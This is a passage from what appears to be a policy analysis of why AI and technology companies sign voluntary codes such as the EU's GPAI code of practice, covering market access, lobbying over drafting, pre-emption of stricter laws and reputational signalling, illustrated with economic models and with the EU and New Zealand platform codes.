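The framework is still valid, and more than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, arguing among other things that the US body that reviews surveillance complaints is not independent. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 31 October (*Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*, Digital Policy Alert, 2025).

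The US Supreme Court created another problem for the framework on 29 June 2026, when it upheld the president's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause in Trump v. Slaughter. EU treaty law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 places where the Commission's decision approving the framework relies on the FTC. noyb, the campaign group of Max Schrems, whose lawsuits ended Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, wants the Commission to withdraw its approval. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, asked in July for a review. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, replied that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Duball also reports that Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge in August but had not filed it by November.

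Microsoft has gone to court to defend the framework. In June 2026 the Court of Justice allowed it to support the Commission against Latombe's appeal, after it argued that a ruling blocking transfers would change its own legal position (Newman (2026), in *Microsoft allowed to intervene in EU-US data transfer framework appeal*). Microsoft's *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows* (2026) gives two reasons, its customers' privacy and "their ability to do business on both sides of the Atlantic". Any company would mention privacy, but the business reason fits Microsoft's conduct better, since a company that only wanted to look careful about privacy could protect European data without fighting for the right to move it. Going to court is also much more expensive than certifying, so it is better evidence of motive.

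### What the GPAI code gives a signatory

Firms do not need to sign the GPAI code to gain or keep access to the European market, because the AI Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike.

Signatories get a recognised way to prove that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this. The Commission says that signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. When the Commission named the first signatories, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

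M is therefore the difference in cost between two ways of obeying the same law. As an invented example, suppose a company that didn't sign would spend $5 million more on lawyers and engineers to design its own proof of compliance. Suppose it also faces a 4 percent chance of a $500 million fine, and signing would halve the expected size of the fine. Signing would then save an expected $10 million in fines and be worth $15 million in total, before subtracting what the code costs the company. That would be enough to persuade many companies, but it is much less than the value of selling in Europe at all.

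It also explains how companies with large European businesses could reach different decisions. If the code requires no more than the Act, a company gives up almost nothing by signing. A company that believes, as Meta did, that the code goes well beyond the Act has to weigh the extra commitments against savings like those in the example. Meta's refusal is hard to reconcile with the accusation that the Commission forced companies to sign, though the prospect of closer scrutiny is a form of pressure.

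### Customers can set the terms too

Companies as well as governments can make market access conditional. Christmann and Taylor (2001), in *Globalization and the environment*, surveyed firms in China and found that those with multinational owners, multinational customers or exports to developed countries did more to control their environmental impact beyond what local rules required. No foreign government had jurisdiction over these factories, but their buyers and owners could take their business or money elsewhere.

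ISO 14001 suits this kind of pressure because a buyer in Germany cannot easily inspect a supplier in Guangdong but can ask for a certificate from an outside auditor. The supplier then has a commercial reason to adopt a standard that neither country's law requires. The survey cannot fully separate this explanation from selection, since multinationals may buy factories that were already cleaner and careful firms may find it easier to win foreign customers. Christmann and Taylor's later study of certified companies in China suggests that the pressure depends partly on monitoring, since firms complied more closely when their customers monitored them better.

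The same mechanism could make an AI pledge matter commercially without any law. If European banks or ministries refused to buy from developers that had not signed the Paris Call, Google and Amazon would have a market reason to sign. The Call does not require buyers to do this, and a buyer that wanted assurance about a model would learn more from the developer's GPAI paperwork.

### Where market size stops explaining signatures

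Market access does not explain why Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have backed all five foreign AI pledges. Only the GPAI code makes it cheaper or legally safer to sell in the host's market. A developer could refuse the Seoul commitments and still sell in Britain and South Korea on the same terms as a signatory. The Dumfries House Principles came from a charity, which does not control access to any market.

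India has an enormous number of potential AI users, but size alone is not enough. The New Delhi commitments carry no licence or legal advantage, so the conditions behind the Brussels effect are mostly missing. Companies may have hoped that signing would earn them goodwill with officials who might later buy their systems or regulate them. That is plausible, and would loosely count as market access, but goodwill could explain a signature in any country. It is therefore a weak explanation without a contract, a permit or an official's promise to support it.

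Meta's record, by contrast, suggests that market access was not its main reason for signing pledges. If it had been, the GPAI code should have been the easiest of the five to accept, because Meta has a large business in Europe and signing brought a legal benefit there. Meta refused that code but signed in Seoul and New Delhi, where signing brought no legal benefit.

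## Do firms sign to influence the rules?

The wish to shape rules explains why companies lobbied so hard over the text of the GPAI code better than it explains why they signed, because companies could take part in the drafting without signing. Meta pressed for changes during the drafting and then refused to sign. Signing gives a company a narrower kind of influence, through a place in the forum where officials and signatories discuss what the finished text means.

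That place could still be valuable. A signatory may hear of new guidance early, comment on it, and get to know the officials who will later judge its compliance. It may also persuade them that the text requires what it already does. Persuading them lowers K, its cost of keeping the pledge, and can raise the cost for rivals that work differently. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes technology companies promoting standards that match their internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to meet them.

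### Three drafts and a final text

The EU added its rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations over the AI Act and wrote them in broad terms, so the code of practice had to supply most of the detail. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write it. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office held a workshop for model developers on 23 October, three weeks before the experts published their first draft. The second draft came out on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline.

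The copyright rules changed most in the companies' favour on datasets that developers obtain ready-made from someone else. Early drafts would have required "copyright due diligence" on such datasets. Google and Microsoft complained in lobbying papers that the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. By the third draft, developers only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts five copyright measures in the final code, and none requires developers to check ready-made datasets.

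Other copyright rules became stricter. The third draft only required developers to make reasonable efforts to keep their web crawlers away from piracy sites (Slaughter and May, *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*). The final text requires crawlers to avoid these sites, and the EU will maintain a list of them (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). CCIA Europe, the technology industry's trade association, complained that the rules on opt-outs and copyright complaints had got worse.

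The most detailed record of what a company wanted on safety is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register. It has no named author, but Microsoft probably filed it, because the register's file on it has the same timestamp, to the second, as an update to the entry for Microsoft's German subsidiary (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

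The table compares the final code with requests from that paper and from the Google and Microsoft papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. A near miss is an event that almost became a serious incident.

| Subject | What companies wanted | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made datasets | No duty to prove that the data respect copyright | No duty to check them |
| Early assessment of each new model's risks | Remove it, and move the useful parts into the company's general safety framework | Companies assess the framework instead, at least once a year |
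| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Make it an optional risk to consider | Not a risk that every signatory must assess, though companies must think about fundamental rights when they list their own risks |
| Near misses | No duty to report them | Still a reason to reassess the framework |
| Harmful manipulation of people by a model | Make it an optional risk to consider | Still a risk that every signatory must assess |
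| Evaluation by outsiders | Make it optional | Still required, with exceptions |

Companies largely got their way on the first two subjects and failed on the last two. The results on discrimination and near misses fall in between. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, described the final text similarly, telling Andrews's publication that developers had "obtained important concessions" but that Parliament's negotiators had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

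The companies' requests may not have caused the changes that followed them. Many of their arguments were legal, chiefly that a code for complying with the Act could not demand more than the Act does, and a careful drafter might have agreed without any lobbying. The evidence of influence is stronger for the change on discrimination, which Google and Microsoft requested in identical wording and the experts made in the next draft.

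The companies also wanted different things. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and was on the list for the developers' workshops, criticised the third draft as too weak. It objected in its *EU AI Act* that the draft cut transparency commitments and discouraged developers from sharing their evaluations.

### Was the code a case of regulatory capture?

Economists sometimes define regulatory capture broadly, as any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Almost all successful lobbying meets that definition, and the GPAI code certainly does. Critics make the more serious charge that developers used access other participants lacked to weaken protections for the public.

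Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence is mostly about access. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part but invited only the model developers to workshops with the experts, and fifteen American companies made up almost half of those invited. Everyone else joined large online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance, voted on one another's questions and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. In a letter that Andrews quotes, members of the European Parliament wrote that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant late changes.

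The consultants who supported the AI Office also had ties to developers. One, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Euronews, 2025). By Corporate Europe Observatory's own account, though, the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they may have affected what the drafters read, but they did not write the code.

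Defenders reply that a regulator cannot write workable rules for a technology without learning from the companies that build it. The developers are also the only ones the code would bind. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the AI Act itself gives model developers the leading role in drawing up a code and other groups a supporting one.

Academics and policy researchers, not the companies, wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI scientists, and Markus Anderljung, who had studied the Brussels effect with Siegmann. The experts worked unpaid and, unlike the committees that write European technical standards, did not need the participants' consensus, and they kept some rules that many participants opposed. But they signed confidentiality declarations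 that last until July 2030, so outsiders cannot yet check how much companies' private comments influenced them.

Both accounts are probably right, because independent drafters still needed companies to sign. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that if the large developers stayed away, the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". The companies knew this, and they had the most influence while their signatures were still in doubt. In early 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation.

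The AI Act requires developers to keep information on the energy they use in developing a model, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. The European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*), and has asked the Commission to be clearer about the alleged gap. If the complaint is right, a company can sign the code to show compliance while doing less than the Act requires.

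### What the Signatory Taskforce offers

Signatories can choose to join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, and most have. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it first met on 30 January 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members.

The Signatory Taskforce has modest powers. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that members can exchange views on how to apply the code, discuss new research, ask for a meeting and comment on guidance documents, although their comments do not replace the AI Office's public consultations. None of the powers Werner lists lets members amend the code or rule on whether a company has complied. The AI Office has published the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members in a document called the Vademecum, and it promises summaries of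 each meeting, excluding commercial secrets. The taskforce resembles the permanent task force under the EU's disinformation code.

The rules require only one meeting a year, but the Taskforce met four times in its first six months. The second meeting, on 13 March, dealt with copyright, one of the subjects companies had fought hardest over during the drafting. Such frequent meetings suggest that the officials or the companies find them useful.

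Companies that have not signed have no equivalent, though they can answer public consultations, as anyone can. The AI Act also has an Advisory Forum, described in the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, but its permanent members are EU agencies and standards bodies, and it covers much more than this code.

Signatories will also see updates to the code, which the European Commission has said it will share for their consideration. It plans to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. Signing does not give firms control over how the code is interpreted, however. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave a detailed interpretation of the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. Its recommendations are based on legal analysis and on practice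 in other safety-critical industries, rather than on what AI companies already do.

### Does the motive fit what companies did?

A company that mainly wanted influence would commit while a text was still open and then join its committees. Companies instead held back while the GPAI code was open. They could not formally sign it before July 2025, and publicly doubting that they would sign served them better than promising to. By the time they signed, the text was fixed. Google seems to have signed more in return for changes it had already won than to win new ones.

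Most signatories did join the Taskforce, as we would expect if they signed to influence the rules, but this is weak evidence about why they signed. Joining adds little burden for a company already bound by the code, and the Taskforce did not meet until six months after the first signatures. Signatories can also free-ride, because if OpenAI persuades officials to read a commitment leniently, even those that never attend benefit. A seat is worth most to a large developer with unusual practices to defend, and very little to most of the smaller signatories.

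Meta's refusal suggests that it valued the seat less than the freedom it would have given up by signing. It had already commented on the drafts, and the changes were evidently not enough. It could still lobby the EU to change the Act, which matters more to Meta than the code does. Signing would also have made its public criticism harder to sustain, and refusing makes any later threat not to sign more believable. These explanations are consistent with Meta's conduct, but no published document confirms them.

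Firms may have had more influence through an earlier pledge. In May 2024 the Seoul signatories promised to write their own safety frameworks. In July 2025 adopting such a framework became the first commitment in the code's safety chapter. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the code's third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and their voluntary international commitments. The EU had already agreed the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, when the companies signed in Seoul, so a far-sighted company could have hoped for this result, though it is unknown whether any did.

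The code also gives leading developers a way to keep setting the standard. Signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in managing serious risks, which is mostly what the leading companies do. If one of them achieves equal or better safety more efficiently by its own method, the code says the method merits consideration for wider use.

### Officials can use the forum too

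Companies that signed the safety chapter agreed to interpret it in line with any guidance the AI Office issues on the AI Act. They therefore accepted in advance that the office would have some influence over their conduct, although they can withdraw if they come to dislike it.

The AI Office used the Taskforce in this way at its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company change its safety approach because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The clauses are a weak point because a company can nearly always find a reckless competitor. Officials told the signatories to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. They also went through what companies must publish about their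 web crawlers.

Five weeks later the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then the Taskforce's members had heard some of what officials expected, which helped them prepare. The Taskforce also gave the AI Office an easy way to press them on points that the code leaves open.

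It is hard to tell how much companies have changed as a result. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. A company would publish such an account whether it had changed its practices or the code had copied what it already did. Marginal-risk clauses offer a clearer test, because a signatory that narrows or drops one must record the change and the reason for it in its framework's changelog, and the AI Office receives every update unredacted.

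## Do firms sign to head off stricter laws?

The threat of a law probably helped persuade American social media companies to sign the EU's code on hate speech in 2016, but signing did not prevent the law. Experiments suggest that voluntary pledges can reduce support for regulation, which gives companies a reason to sign them. It is much harder to show that a pledge stopped or delayed a particular law, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the pledge.

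### What a pledge has to achieve

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a polluting firm trying to reach an agreement, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail. Both can gain from an agreement because the firm can choose the cheapest way to cut its pollution and the government spends less on administration. Their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, shows that when there is only one firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. The firm agrees to smaller cuts when legislation is less likely.

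*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) focuses on the consumers who want a stricter law. They have to spend time and money organising to get one, and will do so only if they expect to gain enough. A firm that voluntarily cleans up some of its pollution reduces what they would gain from a law. It does not have to satisfy its critics completely, as long as the remaining problem is no longer worth a campaign.

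Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 50 percent chance of passing, for an expected cost of $50 million. If a $20 million pledge cuts that chance to 20 percent, the expected total falls to $40 million ($20 million for the pledge plus $20 million for the law), so the company signs. If the pledge leaves the chance at 50 percent, the total is $70 million and the company does not sign. A $20 million pledge saves money only if it lowers the chance by more than 20 percentage points.

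The company also has to decide how much to promise. In the invented figures below, which are in millions of dollars, each extra $10 million spent on the pledge reduces the chance of the law by less than the previous $10 million.

| Cost of the pledge | Chance of the law | Expected cost of the law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 32% | 32 | 42 |
| 20 | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 15% | 15 | 45 |

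The company stops at $20 million because a stronger pledge would cost another $10 million and, by making the law even less likely, save only $5 million. A company with this motive therefore promises just enough to weaken the case for a law, which may be much less than the law would require.

These sums leave out that the staff and systems a company pays for under the pledge often help it comply if the law passes anyway. Suppose the law is 90 percent likely whether or not the company signs, and everything it spends on the pledge would count towards compliance. Not signing has an expected cost of $90 million. Signing costs $20 million now and an expected $72 million later, or $92 million in total. The pledge doesn't make the law less likely, but it adds only $2 million to the company's expected costs, which a small gain in reputation could cover.

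A pledge can also save a firm money by delaying a law, even if the law is certain to pass eventually. If a law would cost $10 million a year from the third year onwards, a pledge that costs $2 million a year and postpones the law to the seventh year saves $28 million over the first six years. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reaches a related conclusion in a formal model, where the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

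Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on toxic chemical releases. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases more where the threat had grown. This supports the theory, but conservation members are also customers and neighbours, so some firms may have worried more about their reputations than about a new law.

### Why some firms leave it to the others

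A law usually applies to a whole industry, so a company benefits when its rivals' pledges prevent one. Suppose ten companies each face the law in the first example, and each signature lowers the chance of its passing by three percentage points, from 50 percent if none sign to 20 percent if all do. If all ten sign, each company's expected cost, including the cost of signing, falls from $50 million to $40 million. But a company deciding alone would spend $20 million to save itself $3 million, so each would rather leave signing to the others, and nobody signs.

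The result changes if the government sets a target for the whole industry and promises a penalty for missing it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100, and its profit falls by the square of the number of units it cuts. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms miss that target, it will impose a tax of $4 a unit, which would lead each firm to emit 8 units and leave it with $64 after tax.

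| | Firm B takes part | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A takes part | A earns 96, B earns 96 | A earns 84, B earns 100 |
| Firm A does not | A earns 100, B earns 84 | A earns 64, B earns 64 |

If both firms take part, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. But either could then earn $100 by dropping out, because the other would cut all 4 units to avoid the tax. If neither takes part, either would do better by cutting all 4 units alone and earning $84. In the stable outcome, one firm makes the whole cut and the other takes no part. This meets the target inefficiently, since one firm's cut of 4 units costs $16, while two cuts of 2 units would cost $8 in total.

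Dawson and Segerson show that this generally holds for larger industries too. Some firms take part, the rest free-ride, and the industry as a whole earns more than it would under the tax. But a harder target can change the outcome. If the regulator wants emissions down to 12 units, the firm that acts alone earns $36, the same as under the tax, so it gains nothing by acting.

This helps explain why large firms dominate lists of signatories even when the law would also apply to small ones. A government is unlikely to drop a bill because one small company made a promise, but it might if the market leader made one. Officials can also reduce free-riding by naming the companies they expect to act.

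### Do pledges reduce the demand for law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on American voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often press for environmental rules. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organisation. Participants first said how much they supported strict measures, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about steps companies might take voluntarily and gave their opinion of the strict measures again.

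The researchers varied how demanding the voluntary step was and how many companies joined. In the packaging example, companies promised to use either 30 or 70 percent recycled content in their containers, and either half or all of the industry took part. Even fairly modest promises made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, especially when every company joined.

In a plain-language summary, Malhotra (2019) reports results from simulations of the political contest over regulation. The side that wanted regulation won 68 percent of the time when there was no voluntary action, 16 percent when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4 percent when the whole industry made a strong one. Strong promises by only part of an industry appear to have made little difference. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

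These results probably overstate the effect outside an experiment. Participants read a clear description of the pledge just before answering and heard no campaigner call it inadequate. Very few voters could name a signatory of the Seoul commitments. The finding for officials and activists matters more, because they follow such pledges closely and have more influence over whether a bill goes forward.

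The experiments concerned American environmental policy. In a 2021 study for the Swiss research programme NRP 73, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer found that voluntary initiatives can also reduce public pressure for rules on how firms behave abroad.

If broad participation matters more than strict terms, the Seoul commitments, with their wide membership and self-set thresholds, are closer than the GPAI code to what an industry would want. That doesn't show that the companies signed to head off stricter laws, because a government that wants as many signatures as possible would also choose loose terms.

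### The EU's codes for social media

The EU's codes on hate speech and disinformation are unusually well documented, largely because the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with European officials. The majority was pressing American companies over their compliance with European speech rules, and its staff published extracts in the committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). The report is partisan. The staff treat the codes as part of a censorship campaign, and they chose which documents to quote. But many of the documents are notes that companies wrote for their own use years before the subpoenas, so they are better evidence of what the companies believed than press releases would be.

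The European Commission launched the hate speech code in May 2016. That December Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, publicly warned Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Microsoft that they would have to "act quickly" to show that "the non-legislative approach can work". Her warning closely resembles the threat in Segerson and Miceli's model. Because she named all four companies, none could easily leave the work to the others.

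In 2017 Germany passed its own law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. A pledge to the European Commission could not bind the German parliament, so it could have prevented only part of the legislation that companies feared.

In 2018 the Commission added the code on disinformation, whose signatories promised, among other things, to "dilute the visibility" of false content. The next year the Commission's incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. The DSA makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, including hate speech and disinformation, and lets the Commission fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide revenue.

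By 2021 officials were no longer presenting the disinformation code as an alternative to a law. In April, Jourová's staff called the code "a bridge to legislation" in a meeting with TikTok's interim chief executive, according to TikTok's notes. A month later the Commission began revising the code so that it could work alongside the DSA. The 2022 version says that following the code should count as a possible way to reduce risk under the DSA.

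A company that signed in 2016 could reasonably have hoped to avoid a law, but that was no longer realistic by 2022. A company that signed then was more like the one in the earlier example, whose spending on the pledge also counts towards compliance, and its motive was closer to market access than to heading off a law.

The codes may still have delayed the law. More than six years passed between the first code and the adoption of the DSA, and officials could have used that time to legislate, though they may have needed it to get many governments to agree. The codes might also have made the law easier to pass by giving officials a tested set of measures and regular contact with the companies. If a pledge raised the chance of the law in the first example from 50 to 60 percent, the company's total expected cost would be $80 million, more than if it had not signed.

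### Could the platforms have refused?

The House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff argue that the codes were never really voluntary, relying heavily on an internal Google email from June 2023 that contains the phrase "we don't really have a choice". The Google employee was discussing whether to join a possible subgroup on generative AI, which Jourová had asked the disinformation code's task force to consider. Google had signed the code years earlier. The email shows that a signatory felt obliged to attend further meetings, a burden of signing that companies may underestimate, but not that anyone forced Google to sign.

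Other documents support the staff's argument better. When officials revised the hate speech code in 2023, they deleted a draft sentence on its "voluntary nature". In September 2024 Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told signatories of the disinformation code that the Commission could take a refusal to join into account when judging whether a platform was obeying the DSA. That gives a company a reason to sign even if it would rather comply in its own way. But she said this two years after the law passed, so it is weak evidence of why companies signed in 2016 or 2018.

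Twitter, now X, withdrew from the disinformation code in May 2023, about four weeks before the Google email. The timing fits the pre-emption model, in which a pledge loses much of its value once the law exists. But Elon Musk had bought the company seven months earlier and wanted looser moderation, which would explain the exit even if legislation played no part. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok faced the same law and stayed, presumably because they still valued the code as a way of showing compliance or wanted to avoid criticism for leaving.

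X remained subject to the DSA. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The Republican staff describe violations concerning X's blue checkmarks and researchers' access to its data, not its departure from the code. They call these violations a pretext for punishing X's defence of free speech, but the decision does not show that leaving the code made a fine more likely.

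Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee reject the majority's account of the DSA. *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, their reply to an earlier majority report from July 2025, argues that the Act leaves companies free to apply European rules only in Europe, and that the earlier report identified just one post that a platform may have removed after a national authority flagged it. It also cites the Commission's figures that platforms make more than 99 percent of moderation decisions under their own terms, while orders from authorities account for less than 0.001 percent of removals.

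Those figures are an answer to the charge that officials order the removal of large numbers of posts. They do not show whether officials influenced the platforms' terms, because a removal under a rule that a platform rewrote after pressure from Brussels would still count as the platform's own decision. The Democrats' reply is about the Act, not about why companies signed the codes. It does not contradict the "bridge to legislation" remark, though an official could have made that remark openly while preparing a law in the ordinary way.

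### New Zealand's code

The same companies signed a similar pledge in New Zealand, a much smaller market. In July 2022 Netsafe, a government-funded online safety group, announced that Meta, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Twitter had signed the Aotearoa New Zealand Code of Practice for Online Safety and Harms. The Reuters story, published by Arab News as *Tech giants to self-regulate in reducing harmful content in New Zealand* (2022), lists Twitch's owner, Amazon, instead of Twitch.

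Signatories promised to reduce harmful content, report on how they do it and support independent evaluation of the results. NZTech, an industry lobby group, took responsibility for making sure they kept these promises. Critics told Reuters that the companies had dodged government regulation.

The critics had a reasonable case. The government was already reviewing its rules on harmful content when the companies signed, so they faced a possible law. Signing also required little new work. Vine's *Feedback invited on NZ's draft Code of Practice for Online Safety* quotes a statement on the draft in which Netsafe acknowledged that many platforms were "already undertaking a great deal of work" of this kind. A company that can promise what it already does benefits from signing even if that makes the law only slightly less likely.

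The Department of Internal Affairs proposed a new regulator for online platforms in 2023, and the government dropped the plan in 2024. The code may have headed off the regulator, but a change of government explains the outcome at least as well. An election had taken place in between, and the new coalition had its own objections to the plan.

Companies may also sign to influence rules in other countries. Netsafe's announcement described the code as a benchmark for the Asia-Pacific region, and a company might accept a mild text in New Zealand in the hope that larger countries would copy it. That could make signing worthwhile even where the local market is tiny.

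The two cases had opposite outcomes, but neither outcome is strong evidence of motive, because companies decide whether to sign before they know what the legislature will do. Platforms may have signed in Brussels to avoid a law that passed anyway. They may have signed in New Zealand for other reasons, even though no law followed. Jourová's warning is better evidence, because the companies heard it while they were deciding how far to carry out their promises.

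X left the EU code, which a regulator could enforce through the DSA, but may still belong to the New Zealand code, which the industry body Tech New Zealand runs. Tech New Zealand has continued to name X among the companies that joined, though this may only record who signed in 2022.

### AI pledges and the British bill

Pre-emption is a poor explanation for signing the GPAI code, because the AI Act was already law. It could explain pledges in countries that have not yet legislated on the most advanced models, where the public's existing views on regulation may matter. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries in which people compared packages of possible AI rules. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, but respondents in Brazil leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology firms, and those in India and South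 Africa had no significant preference. Unlike Malhotra and colleagues' study, the experiment did not test whether a pledge changes people's minds. Its results suggest that a company hoping to avoid a law by making a pledge would meet more public resistance in some countries than in others.

In December 2026, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

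This fits the pre-emption model in one respect, since developers made promises at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, and the bill has since become a lower priority. A company that expects a bill to be expensive gains from each year of delay, even if Parliament eventually passes one. But a government could prefer international principles for reasons unrelated to companies' pledges. It may fear that developers would release their models later in Britain than elsewhere, or think that rules in one medium-sized country would do little about models that American companies build. Burnham also wants an international agreement on human control of AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

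The Dumfries House Principles cannot easily explain the decision either, because the Ditchley Foundation published them four days after Burnham set out the government's position on 30 November. Ministers may have known about the discussions in advance, but that would need evidence. If a minister cited the companies' pledges as a reason to wait, that would show that the pledges had an effect, but not that companies signed them to head off stricter laws. Showing that would take something like the documents that Congress obtained from the social media platforms.

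## Do firms sign to improve their reputation?

American investment funds that signed the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) took in much more money afterwards, although their shareholdings were no more responsible than before. This is good evidence that a firm can gain from a pledge just by being seen to sign it. The benefit of signing a foreign AI pledge is much harder to measure, so the case that AI companies sign for their reputations depends more on inference.

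### When a signature separates good firms from poor ones

The standard model of signaling comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see how much education they have. In Spence's main example, education does nothing for productivity, but the employer can still learn from it because more productive people need less money, time or effort to get it. If it took everyone the same money, time and effort, everyone would get the same amount of education and the employer would learn nothing from it.

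Suppose signing a pledge is worth 10 to any firm and costs a careful firm 6 and a careless one 14. The careful firm gains 4 by signing and the careless firm would lose 4, so only the careful firm signs, and outsiders can trust the signature. If the costs are instead 2 and 3, the careful firm gains 8 and the careless one gains 7, so both sign and outsiders can't use the signature to tell them apart. The careless firm's cost is higher in both cases, but the signature distinguishes the firms only when the value of signing falls between the two costs.

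A sponsor can sometimes fix this by making the pledge more demanding. If a pledge four times as demanding costs the careful firm 8 and the careless firm 12, the careless firm drops out. If the pledge is six times as demanding as the original, the costs rise to 12 and 18, and neither firm signs.

The careless firm's cost of 14 in the first case assumes that it does what it promised. If nobody checks, it can sign, change nothing and pay perhaps 1 for a lawyer's time. A careful firm that means to keep its word still pays 6. If the signature were worth 5 instead of 10, the careless firm would sign and the careful one wouldn't, so signing would suggest that a firm was careless. Most cases are less extreme, because careful firms often already do what a pledge asks. But a signature that costs little isn't always even weak evidence in a firm's favour.

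In Spence's model, employers find out how productive their new staff are and adjust the wages they offer the next applicants. A company's customers may never find out whether it kept a safety pledge, so signing can benefit the company for years even if signers are no safer than other firms.

### Who is watching

A foreign firm's signature has at least five possible audiences. Host officials may be deciding on contracts or inspections. Business customers may want a document to put on file when they choose a supplier. Investors may hope that a signatory is less likely to have an expensive scandal. The firm's staff may want to work for a responsible company, and rivals that have signed may notice which firms have not.

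Staff and rivals are probably the hardest to impress with an empty promise, because engineers can see whether anything changed at work after the announcement and rivals know what normal practice looks like. Most research on reputation concerns officials and customers, who see less.

Many of the people a firm wants to impress live outside the host country. Investors in New York and researchers in San Francisco can read about a signing in Paris or New Delhi, so the publicity a host provides can help a firm's reputation even if the host's own market hardly matters to the firm.

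### The handicap of being foreign

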